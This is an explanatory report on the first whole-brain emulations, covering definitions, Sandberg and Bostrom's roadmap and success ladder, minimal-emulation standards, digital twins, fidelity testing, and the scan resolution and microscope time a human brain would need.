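# The first whole-brain emulations: what form they are likely to take and where they would run

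## What a whole-brain emulation is and how one would be made

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as the brain did, and for the same reasons. Engineers would build it from a detailed scan of a particular brain. Readers of science fiction may know the idea as "uploading". No human emulation exists, and in May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, thought one was likely still a few decades away.

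Two documents set out most of the technical case. The older, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), came out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on 26 and 27 May 2007. Specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. They avoided social and economic effects, theory of mind, identity and ethics, on the grounds that those discussions would go better once people understood the brain better. Sandberg and Bostrom call the roadmap a first draft.

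Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the subject again, covering the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. It too leaves out ethics and social questions, along with consciousness and whether an emulation would preserve anyone's personality. According to the project's page, which has the same title, work began in November 2024 and the final version came out in January 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

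### Brains and computers in outline

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signals down a fibre called the axon, which may be a fraction of a centimetre long or more than a metre (Kelly, *Neurons and Glia*, 2022). Support cells called glia surround the neurons, nourish them, insulate their axons and help to regulate new connections.

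At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it climbs to about −50 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, or action potential, which is an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels the length of the axon. The axon meets the next neuron at a junction called a synapse. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Action potentials and synapses* gives the width of the gap there as 20 to 40 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

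A brain learns through changes called plasticity, mainly changes in its synapses as they are used. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that synapses could change depending on how active they were. The Queensland Brain Institute's *What is synaptic plasticity?* describes these changes as a probable contributor to memory storage. A model without lasting plasticity could react to things but not form new long-term memories.

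A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse. Researchers have complete connectomes for the worm C. elegans, with about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly, with about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain imaged in such detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

A brain model needs a computer fast enough to keep updating its neurons, with enough memory to hold their current state and the strength of every synapse. Speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. Memory is measured in bytes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a fairly simple digital neuron needs one to ten million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to roughly 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPS and 86 terabytes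 to 8.6 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). More detailed neurons would need more speed and memory.

### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator is a program that lets one computer run software written for another by mimicking the other machine's hardware, and Sandberg and Bostrom take it as their model case. The emulator reproduces the old machine's processor, memory, input and output, but usually not the electronics inside the chips, because for most purposes only the stored bits and how the machine processes them matter. To get an old analogue video effect right, for example, the programmer may still have to model the circuit itself.

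A simulation, by contrast, matches the outward results without necessarily copying what produced them. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

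Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Write x(t) for the complete state of the brain at time t, I(t) for its input and O(t) for its output. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A brain can be described by a state x, a rule f that turns the present state and input into the next state, and a rule g that gives the output for each state. A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

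No brain model could meet this standard for long if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error at the start grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that passed this test would do things the original might have done, although it would not predict the original's exact behavior.

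A model's size does not determine whether it is an emulation or a simulation. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics processors. But they had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan, which is much too coarse to show single cells, so by the definition above their model was a very large simulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a newer plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Predicting a brain's responses well would not by itself make such a model an emulation.

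The definition doesn't specify how detailed the copy has to be. A model might reproduce every spike while only approximating the underlying chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom call the choice of "relevant properties" a crucial issue. Emulating a computer bit by bit works because engineers designed chips so that their logic does not depend on the exact currents in their circuits. Nobody designed the brain, so experiments have to settle whether it has a similar level that can be emulated without copying the physical details beneath it.

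### Scan, translate, run

Scanning would start with a dead brain. Technicians would fix the tissue with chemicals or freeze it, stain it to make cell membranes visible, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice, today usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on destructive scanning because it is technologically the simplest approach. With no patient to protect, operators can use higher energies and harsher treatments, and take as long as they need.

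The scan would capture the brain's structure but not its activity, so anything held only as a pattern of firing, such as working memory, would be lost. Sandberg and Bostrom expect amnesia for the time just before the scan but no wider loss, since people have remained themselves after comas and after near-drownings in cold water during which brain activity stopped. Those cases are good evidence that a brain can restart from its structure, but weaker evidence that fixed and sliced tissue still shows everything a restart needs, because the brains that recovered still had all their chemistry in place.

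Zanichelli and colleagues add a stage before the scan, in which the brain is recorded while its owner is alive. The recordings would first be used to tune the model, by showing how each neuron behaves, and later to check it. This is becoming practical in small transparent animals. In humans, single-neuron recording happens only in clinical settings and covers tiny volumes, and they expect whole-brain recording to remain extremely difficult in any mammal. They therefore propose learning in small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying that knowledge to scans of larger brains. A first human emulation would probably depend on this approach working.

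The next step, translation, turns the stack of images into a model. Software has to line up the slices, remove noise, fill in damaged patches, trace each neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses. Tracing membranes by hand takes one to two hours per cubic micrometre, according to the roadmap. A human brain is on the order of 10^15 cubic micrometres, so tracing it all by hand would take one person more than a hundred billion years of continuous work. Programs now do most of the tracing, and people correct their mistakes.

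Tracing yields the wiring, but the model also needs parameters, which set how strong each synapse is, how readily each neuron fires and how quickly it recovers. One database of cortical neurons that Sandberg and Bostrom cite records 234 geometric measurements for its cells, which an image might supply, but also 135 electrical ones, which come from stimulating living cells. Some electrical properties can be inferred from anatomy. For example, synapses with a thick density on the receiving side are mainly excitatory, and those with a thin one appear to be inhibitory. But for one common type of cortical cell, some studies found a link between shape and firing pattern and others found none. Inferring parameters from structure is probably the weakest step in the procedure. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed reading a synapse's strength from its shape among the major unresolved issues, and in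 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called inferring function from structure "an unsolved challenge".

The computer runs the model in small time steps, calculating the new state of every neuron and synapse at each step from the previous state and the incoming signals. Some of those signals have to come from a body. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, the brain model exchanges nerve signals with a body model, which moves in a model of its surroundings. A robot could replace both the body model and the modelled surroundings, and the computer would not have to be inside the robot. Supervising software would allocate computing power, make backups and monitor for errors. A crude body might be enough at first, but probably not for long, because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

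The makers of an emulation would also have to decide whether to include the spinal cord. It has only about one neuron for every ten thousand in the brain, so including it would add almost nothing to the work. The cord also stores some learned control of movement. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation given a generic cord might need months of its own time to adapt, with its simulated body essentially paralysed until then.

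Research on the fruit fly shows how well the sequence works today. Researchers spent about five years turning images of a fly's brain into a connectome. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, made a model from it, fed artificial sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and watched the activity spread. Schons reports that the results matched recordings from real flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming. But most of the model brain was silent during the test, and the model could not fly, sing or learn.

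### What the roadmap takes for granted

Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind their plan. In plain words, the computational and biological ones are:

- Computability: an ordinary computer can in principle calculate what a brain does, or at least everything in it that affects behaviour.
- No need to understand the whole: it is enough to know the parts and how they interact.
- Scale separation: at some level of detail above single atoms, a modeller can ignore everything smaller and still get the behaviour right.
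- Understandable components: science can describe the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Affordable simulation: a computer that people could really build can run the resulting model.
- The brain matters most: accurate behaviour requires the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it.

Scale separation is the most important assumption, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible without it. They also qualify the second assumption. They argue that researchers can copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, but need enough theory to tell which data matter and to notice when a model has gone wrong.

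The list leaves out consciousness because a model that behaves like a person, even one that could do a person's job, does not seem to require any strong philosophical assumption. Only the further claim that the model has experiences of its own requires one, and for that claim Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the same mental state can exist in different physical materials.

They focused mainly on when and how emulation would first arrive, and less on its eventual best form. They expected the earliest emulations to differ from later ones, and perhaps to include more biological detail, because nobody would yet know which details a modeller could safely leave out. Suppose all three steps have worked once, on one human brain. What would that first emulation be like?

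## What would count as the first human emulation

Which model counts as the first human emulation depends partly on what people agree to call an emulation. A laboratory with a scanned human brain might get its model to sleep and wake years before the model could talk, and even longer before it talked like the original person. News outlets could report any of these milestones as the first human emulation.

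### The roadmap's ladder

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements in a series of success criteria. The table lists each criterion and how an outsider might check it.

| Step | Name | What it requires | Can anyone test it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions | Yes, by experiments on tissue |
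| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Yes, by inspecting the images |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the scan has a counterpart in the model | Yes, by spot checks |
| 3 | Functional emulation | A substantial range of basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness | Yes, against recordings |
| 4 | Generic emulation | The full range of normal human behaviour and learning | Yes, against normal people |
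| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity more like one particular brain than any other, with most of its memories and skills | Yes, given enough data on the original |
| 6a | Social role | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job, and acceptance in it | Partly |
| 6b | Mind | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had | No agreed test |
| 6c | Personal identity | Being the same person, or a surviving continuation of that person | No, this is a philosophical question |

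Sandberg and Bostrom do not count the first three entries as emulations, though researchers would find them useful. The lowest entry they do count has fairly modest requirements, and a model that slept and woke in a lifelike way might meet them without speaking.

Steps 4 and 5 are not strictly in order. An emulation with fixed synapses could keep a lifetime of memories but form no new ones. It would fail step 4, which requires normal learning, but still have a good claim to step 5. Some people with severe amnesia are in a similar condition, and their families still recognise them.

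Step 6a is hard to test because it depends on other people. If the law barred emulations from practising medicine, an emulated doctor could not reach this step in her old job, however good her diagnoses were. For step 6c, Sandberg and Bostrom ask whether a person facing the scan would be rational to care about the emulation's future as her own. They allow that even an exact physical copy of a brain might not meet this criterion. They call steps 6a to 6c poorly understood and confine their analysis to steps 1 to 5. Individual emulation, step 5, is therefore the most demanding step that measurement alone could establish.

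### Minimal brain emulation

From step 3 upwards, the ladder grades what a model does. A newer standard grades how its makers built it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report, set five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, down to single synapses, constrains its wiring.
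- It models the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, meaning units that add up their inputs and fire but have no shape.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes, which is milliseconds.

The list doesn't mention learning or a body, so a fixed-synapse emulation could qualify.

"Approximately all" has two definitions. In their report, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model whole-brain if it has at least 90% of the brain's neurons, while the report's website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A human model could omit about 9 billion neurons under the first definition and about 4 billion under the second. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons puts the Berkeley fly model at just over 127,000 neurons, about 91% of the fly's 140,000, so it meets the 90% threshold but not the 95% one.

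Counting neurons is a crude measure. The cerebellum mainly coordinates movement but holds about four-fifths of human neurons, so a model without it would fail both rules badly. A model that lacked only the brainstem would pass both, although a brain cannot stay awake without a brainstem.

A model that meets the five requirements is an emulation, even if it is a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, or how closely the model's predictions match measurements of the real brain, as a separate matter of degree. If engineers wired up a complete human connectome but set the excitatory synapses too strong, the model might go into a seizure as soon as it started. It would still be a minimal brain emulation, even though it had not reached step 3. By this standard, a useless model built soon after the first complete scan could be the first human emulation.

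Schons's guide proposes a much stricter working definition, since no official one exists. Its "biologically faithful" emulation needs a verified wiring diagram, neurons divided into compartments, non-neural cells, full growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. "Faithful" here refers to the model's components, not to how well it matches measurements, so a network of point neurons would fail even if it behaved exactly like its original for years. If everyone adopted this definition, the first emulation would come later and include far more biological detail.

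### Four borderline cases

Zanichelli and colleagues' language model trained on a diary fails the minimal standard because no part of it corresponds to a neuron in the writer's brain. A diary also contains very little data. A million words of English take up about 6 megabytes, while the lowest estimate of the memory a human emulation would need is 86 terabytes, about 14 million times as much.

Yet the diary model might appear to reach step 6a. Schons notes that language models imitate a person better when they train on more of that person's writing and speech, and acquaintances who only exchanged messages with such a model might well accept it as the person. Passing for someone is therefore poor evidence of emulation unless people also know how the model was made.

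A model built from a scanned brain that ran correctly for only three seconds would meet the minimal standard, which sets no length of time. Three seconds might be enough to show slow-wave sleep, whose waves come roughly once a second, but not to show that the model could learn or recall events from the person's life. If the run ended because the makers ran out of computer time, they lack only evidence and could resume it later. If it ended because the activity died away or turned into a seizure, the model is wrong. A model is most likely to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition in a short run, because small errors have had little time to grow.

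A generic emulation, one that doesn't copy any particular person, could come about in two ways. Engineers might assemble it from pieces of many brains, much as the original worm connectome was a composite of several animals. Or they might scan one person's brain well enough to preserve its general plan but not the personal details. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that the reconstruction of a fly larva's brain probably missed some synapses, and warn that such errors in a human could erase or distort memories.

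A generic emulation would qualify at step 4 of the ladder. Whether it would meet the minimal standard is less clear, because a wiring diagram pieced together from many people is not an accurate map of any one person's brain. Humans pose a special difficulty because normal adult behaviour includes speech, and people can only speak languages they have learned. A generic adult would therefore need some sort of past, and nobody knows whether memories combined from several people would make sense to the emulation.

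The last case is a copy of an existing emulation that needs less computing power. The emulation's owners could record its activity in millions of situations and train a smaller neural network to reproduce it. They would have much more to work from than a diary, since they could put any question to the full emulation and also read its internal states. The compressed emulation would probably still be a simulation by the strict definition, which requires the states of model and brain to match one to one. A network with less memory has fewer possible states, so some distinct brain states would have to share a single network state. The exception would be a compression that removed only redundancy, such as combinations of activity that never occur.

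The difference would show up in situations outside the training, such as a simulated stroke. A full emulation contains the cells that a stroke would damage, while the compressed network may have nothing that corresponds to them. But every emulation leaves out some detail, so if the compressed network's units turned out to match groups of neurons that act together, and damage to them had the right effects, it would be fair to call it a coarser emulation. A compressed emulation couldn't be the first, since it needs a full one to learn from, but it might be the first that many people could afford to run.

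### Digital twins

Researchers can also train a network directly on recordings of a living brain, producing what is often called a digital twin. A team including Stanford's Andreas Tolias made one of the mouse visual cortex. According to Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, the team used the same general approach as ChatGPT, but trained the model on brain activity recorded while mice watched action films. The twin could predict how neurons would respond to new images. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares the twin to a flight simulator on which scientists could practise experiments.

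Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to build a digital twin of the human brain, on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter reports that the team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. In the first of ten campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. As of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit them.

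The project will use two kinds of scanner because each misses something. Chan (2026) explains in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that a 7-tesla functional MRI machine can track activity in specific areas but is poor at timing. A wearable helmet of magnetic sensors has millisecond precision but struggles to locate the source of a signal. Neither can resolve single cells. Researchers who imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex synapse by synapse identified about 16,000 neurons in it. The MRI machine has a resolution of about a millimetre, so it would give roughly one reading for all of them.

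The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a "super-resolution" hypothesis that a model that has to match both kinds of recording and the volunteers' behaviour will predict brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can measure. The institute thinks the predictions could rival recordings from inside the brain. Researchers could test them against recordings from patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

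Even if the hypothesis is right, the twin would copy patterns of activity but not the wiring that produces them. Many different sets of synapses can produce the same activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters.

It would also leave out most of what makes a person an individual. A hundred and forty hours in scanners cannot sample a lifetime of memories, and the project will train one model across many people. An essay in The Transmitter suggests that such models work because brains share "characters" and "grammatical rules" in their neural activity, which a model can learn much as a chatbot learns the regularities of text. An emulation of a particular person also has to preserve how that person's brain differs from others.

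Some twins do represent individuals. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes "twin brains" of real children, which are neural networks personalised to each child, from research on mathematical learning disabilities. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) takes a more mechanistic approach. It describes recent whole-brain models as largely "descriptive simulators", and combines a person's anatomy with a neuronal-scale model in which researchers can intervene. But a living person's anatomy has to come from a scanner that cannot detect synapses, so this is not an emulation either.

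IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026) uses "digital twin" in a much stronger sense, for a recreation of a single brain that can still learn, adapt and respond like the original. That would be an individual emulation with working plasticity. A press release about the first digital twin of a human brain could mean either this or a trained network, and the trained network will almost certainly come first.

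### Partial emulations

A partial emulation copies only one part of a brain, including its cells and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom do not include partial emulations on their ladder but call them important milestones.

Two large models of parts of rodent brains don't quite qualify as emulations. Schons describes one of about 52,000 neurons from the mouse visual cortex and another of 4.2 million rat neurons, about 2% of a rat's total. Their makers had to rely on assumptions about the connections, because the largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail is only about a cubic millimetre. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, says there are too few validated attempts to rebuild a circuit from a scan and show that it does everything the original tissue did.

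Some parts of the brain, such as the retina, are easier to copy in isolation than others. The retina takes in light and sends its output down a single nerve, so researchers can supply realistic input and know where to find the output. A patch of cortex gets most of its input from other neurons in the brain, so researchers would have to invent those signals.

Useful partial emulations should come before any whole one, because brain regions and processes vary greatly in how hard they are to record and model. Electrical signals take milliseconds and scientists understand them fairly well, while changes in gene activity alter a neuron over hours or days and are harder to study. Researchers will solve the easier problems first, so they will have working models of some parts and processes well before they have all of them. This would not hold if a single advance delivered everything at once, such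 as a scanner that produced nothing for years and then a complete brain scan.

The argument is convincing about the order, but less so about the length of the gap or the usefulness of partial emulations. A scanner and tracing software good enough for one region of cortex would probably work on most others, so the last regions might follow soon after the first. An accurate model of a patch of cortex might interest neuroscientists, and perhaps AI developers, without doing anything useful by itself. The argument is stronger for models that cover every region but leave out some functions. A fixed-synapse emulation, for example, leaves out lasting change, so people could reasonably call it either a partial emulation or the first whole one.

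### How to tell whether it worked

Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations. Linssen and Koene propose measuring fidelity, which they define as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the real person. They want a battery of tests at two levels.

At the level of the network, testers would look at how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, how strongly neurons fire together and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose errors caused by the computation itself. If the model's time steps are too long, for example, neurons fire in artificial synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get shorter. Engineers can check for such errors by running the same model with different settings and comparing the results. They will mostly lack recordings of the same human brain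 at this level, so they will have to compare the emulation with what is typical of human brains.

Psychologists already use most of the behavioural tests. In the Stroop test, a person sees the word "red" printed in green ink and must name the ink colour, which measures control of attention. In an N-back test, the person watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter a set number of places earlier, which measures working memory. Linssen and Koene would add tests of language, planning, movement and social understanding, then questions about personal memories and aptitude tests in the person's own field.

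The emulation should match the original person's test scores, not beat them. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Linssen and Koene suggest testing right after the upload, because life without a biological body could itself change someone's personality and goals.

All this requires the person to have taken the same tests before the scan. If someone were scanned after a sudden death, the emulation could be compared only with school records, work and relatives' memories. The original should also take the tests more than once, since people's scores vary from day to day. A reasonable target would be for the emulation's scores to differ from the original's no more than the original's own scores differed between sittings.

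In Sandberg and Bostrom's personalised Turing test, people who knew the original person would try to tell whether responses came from that person or from the emulation. Destructive scanning rules out a live comparison, so the organisers would have to record the person's answers before the scan. They would also need many trials. Judges who only guessed would usually get between 40 and 60 answers right out of 100, so a test of that size could miss a small but real difference.

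A good imitation might pass this test too. Linssen and Koene accept that passing even a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues want to test more than the prediction of activity, including behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference. For example, an emulation should react as a brain would when testers silence a group of its neurons. Testers cannot do this to an imitation that has no such neurons.

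Engineers can test part of the method before anyone scans a human brain. For the Brain Emulation Challenge, Carboncopies generates artificial brains in which every connection is known, and the data that scanning them would produce. Researchers try to reconstruct the brain from the data and then find out what they got wrong. Success would show that the reconstruction software works on artificial tissue, which may be simpler than real tissue.

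The strongest test of an individual emulation would be to ask it about things the person remembered but had never written down. Before the scan, she could describe a few hundred such memories in a sealed file, and relatives could confirm some of them. If the engineers built the emulation without access to the file or the relatives, and it answered far more of the questions correctly than chance or general knowledge would allow, the memories must have come from the scan.

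## How finely the brain must be scanned

An emulation can recall only what the scan captured. If memories lie mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly, the scanner has to find nearly every synapse, and the tracing software has to follow the fibres from each one back to the two neurons it connects. Tracing is probably harder, since one error along an axon can assign hundreds of synapses to the wrong neuron.

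### Where the roadmap's figure comes from

Sandberg and Bostrom call for a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, based on the thinnest parts of a neuron that carry signals. Some axons are only about 50 nanometres across, as are the necks of some dendritic spines, the tiny stalks on which many synapses sit. An image needs several pixels across an object to show its outline reliably, and 5-nanometre pixels put about ten across such an axon. The 50-nanometre dimension is the thickness of a typical slice.

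The specialists at the 2007 workshop chose these dimensions for emulations with a level of detail between a spiking model and one that also tracks the chemistry inside each neuron. They relied on judgement because nobody had built an emulation to test the dimensions on. The slice thickness is the weak point, because an axon that runs sideways may lie within one or two slices, so losing a single slice can cut it. An axon that runs straight down through the slices is fairly easy to follow, since it appears as a dot in each.

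The number of volume elements, or voxels, follows from a short calculation:

5 × 5 × 50 nm = 1,250 nm³ per voxel

1.4 litres of brain = 1.4 × 10^24 nm³

1.4 × 10^24 ÷ 1,250 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 voxels

Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of voxels at 1.1 × 10^21 in one place and 1.4 × 10^21 in another. Dividing the brain's volume by the volume of one voxel gives the lower number. At one byte per voxel, the images would fill about 1.1 zettabytes, or 1.1 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1 to 1.4 zettabytes for a human brain using 10-nanometre cubes, and about half an exabyte (0.0005 zettabytes) for a mouse brain.

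A scan somewhat coarser than the roadmap's may be enough to trace the wiring. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) treats tissue as potentially traceable if the voxels are cubes less than 18 nanometres wide, or blocks smaller than 13 × 13 × 46 nanometres, because several groups have traced neurons at about those sizes. An 18-nanometre cube has nearly five times the volume of the roadmap's voxel, and scanning a human brain at that size would produce about 206 exabytes of data. The paper calls these best-case numbers, since tracing also depends on contrast, even staining and undamaged tissue.

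Storage would be expensive but not prohibitive. At the 2023 disk price of $11 per terabyte used by Collins and colleagues, 1.1 zettabytes would cost about $12 billion. They cite a compression method that shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without much harm to the tracing, which could cut the cost to about $100 million. Engineers could also trace and then delete each batch of images as it arrived, but they could not recheck those images if they later found a mistake.

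### Electron microscopy

Every complete connectome that Collins and colleagues list came from electron microscope images. Technicians stain the fixed tissue with osmium and other heavy metals, which collect in cell membranes. They then embed the tissue in plastic and cut it with a diamond knife into slices 30 to 50 nanometres thick. The microscope detects electrons that either pass through each slice or scatter back from its surface. The images are sharp enough to count the vesicles (packets of neurotransmitter) inside a single synapse.

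Some machines collect each slice on a long tape, which researchers can store and image again. Others image the face of the block, destroy the top layer with a knife or an ion beam, then image the layer below. This avoids the risk of tearing or folding a fragile slice, but researchers can image each layer only once.

Collecting slices was a serious obstacle in 2008, when technicians often scooped them off the surface of water with an eyelash. Collins and colleagues describe a tape system that collects more than 4,000 slices a day, each about one square millimetre. One such instrument would still need about 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so it would take one instrument about 20,000 years, although wider knives would reduce that.

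Electron microscope images show shape but very little chemistry, which is their main shortcoming. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the images contain minimal information about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors are present at a synapse or how ion channels are distributed along a membrane. Two synapses could therefore look the same but affect the next neuron quite differently.

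### Expansion microscopy

Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate objects closer together than about 200 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets round this limit by enlarging the tissue. A technician soaks a block of fixed brain in the ingredients of a hydrogel, a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and the gel sets throughout the tissue. Chemical treatment then loosens the tissue so that it can stretch. When the technician adds water, the gel swells and pulls the contents of the cells apart while roughly keeping their arrangement. A second round of gel and water brings the enlargement to 16-fold or more in each direction. At 16-fold, the 200-nanometre limit corresponds to about 12 nanometres of the original brain.

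Antibodies that carry fluorescent dyes can then stick to particular proteins in the tissue. A microscope can distinguish perhaps four to six of these labels at once, and repeated rounds of staining can bring the total to about 20. Expansion microscopy can therefore show a synapse together with some of its receptors, which electron microscopy generally cannot do.

In 2024 Tavakoli and colleagues showed that expanded tissue could also be used for dense tracing. Using a method called LICONN, they enlarged mouse cortex 16-fold and imaged it with a standard type of light microscope, at an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Software traced the neurons and people corrected its errors, as they do with electron microscope images.

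Expansion has its own problems. Gels can distort over long distances or get damaged in handling, and cell boundaries do not always stain consistently. Collins and colleagues note that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long. Its volume would be over 16 cubic metres, so technicians would have to cut the brain into blocks, about 1.2 million if each was a cubic millimetre before expansion.

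The tracing software could mismatch an axon at any cut. A 10-centimetre axon would cross about a hundred boundaries between blocks. If the software matched it correctly 99% of the time at each boundary, it would trace the whole axon correctly only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To trace 99% of such axons correctly, it would need to be right at 99.99% of crossings.

Protein barcodes could help trace neurons across damaged tissue. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes PRISM, a method from the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio. Researchers use genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random selection of protein tags. After expanding the tissue, they stain for the tags a few at a time, and each neuron shows its own combination of colours. If a neuron's branch disappears into a damaged patch, the software can look for a fragment with the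 same combination on the other side.

A pilot study in mouse hippocampus used 18 tags, which allow 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that researchers have mapped holds some 120,000 neurons. If every combination were equally likely, more than a third of those neurons would share theirs with another of them, and the software would still have to use shape and position to tell them apart. Unique codes for all 86 billion human neurons would require at least 37 tags, and considerably more if the codes were assigned at random.

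For a human emulation, the bigger difficulty is that only living neurons can make the tags. The person would need a genetic treatment some time before death, and it would have to reach almost every neuron. Nobody could barcode a brain already in storage. The first human scan may well have to be done without barcodes, even if they turn out to be the cheapest way to map a mouse brain.

X-ray microscopes are a third option. They can image much thicker slices and have resolved synapses, but Zanichelli and colleagues judge them too slow at present to scan a whole brain.

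### How long one human brain would take

Imaging work is usually measured in microscope-years, the work one microscope does in a year of continuous running. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image roughly 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain, assuming a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

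A light-sheet microscope called ExA-SPIM, which illuminates a thin layer of tissue at a time, records voxels 56 times as fast, though not yet finely enough for dense tracing. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

The table lists these numbers alongside figures for three electron microscope systems that Collins and colleagues compare, and a projection that Schons takes from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British research charity.

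| System | Status | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six converted electron microscopes, 2020 | Imaged 1 mm³ | 1,500 | 3.6 million |
| 61-beam electron microscope, 2024 | Imaged 1 mm³ | 438 | 1.05 million |
| Beam-deflecting electron microscope, 2024 | Projected speed | 140 | 333,000 |
| Wellcome's plan for a mouse, 2023 | Projection | 100 | 240,000 |
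| LICONN | Imaged 0.001 mm³ | 370 | 900,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times faster | Hypothetical | 7 | 16,000 |

Some of these figures are optimistic. The speed for the beam-deflecting microscope seems to assume that the microscope runs continuously. Its builders' own estimate, which assumes the machines run 65% of the time, implies about 490,000 microscope-years for a human brain. The hypothetical LICONN figure covers only one pass over the tissue, but reading 18 barcode tags at four to six per pass would take three to five passes, or 48,000 to 80,000 microscope-years.

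Sandberg and Bostrom were more optimistic about electron microscopes. They imagined 1,000 machines with 1,000 beams each, every beam recording a million voxels a second. They also assumed that only a tenth of the brain would need the finest resolution, since thick fibres and the insides of cell bodies could be imaged more coarsely. At 10^12 voxels a second, the remaining 1.1 × 10^20 voxels would take about three and a half years to scan. They thought a thousand-beam microscope could be built within ten years, but in 2024 the fastest commercial model that Collins and colleagues mention had 91 beams. Sandberg and Bostrom were right that microscopes already had the necessary resolution, but too hopeful about how soon anyone could scan a large brain at that resolution.

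Wellcome's plan for scanning a whole mouse brain would use 20 electron microscopes for about five years. These figures are a projection, and the cubic millimetre mapped so far is about a five-hundredth of the brain.

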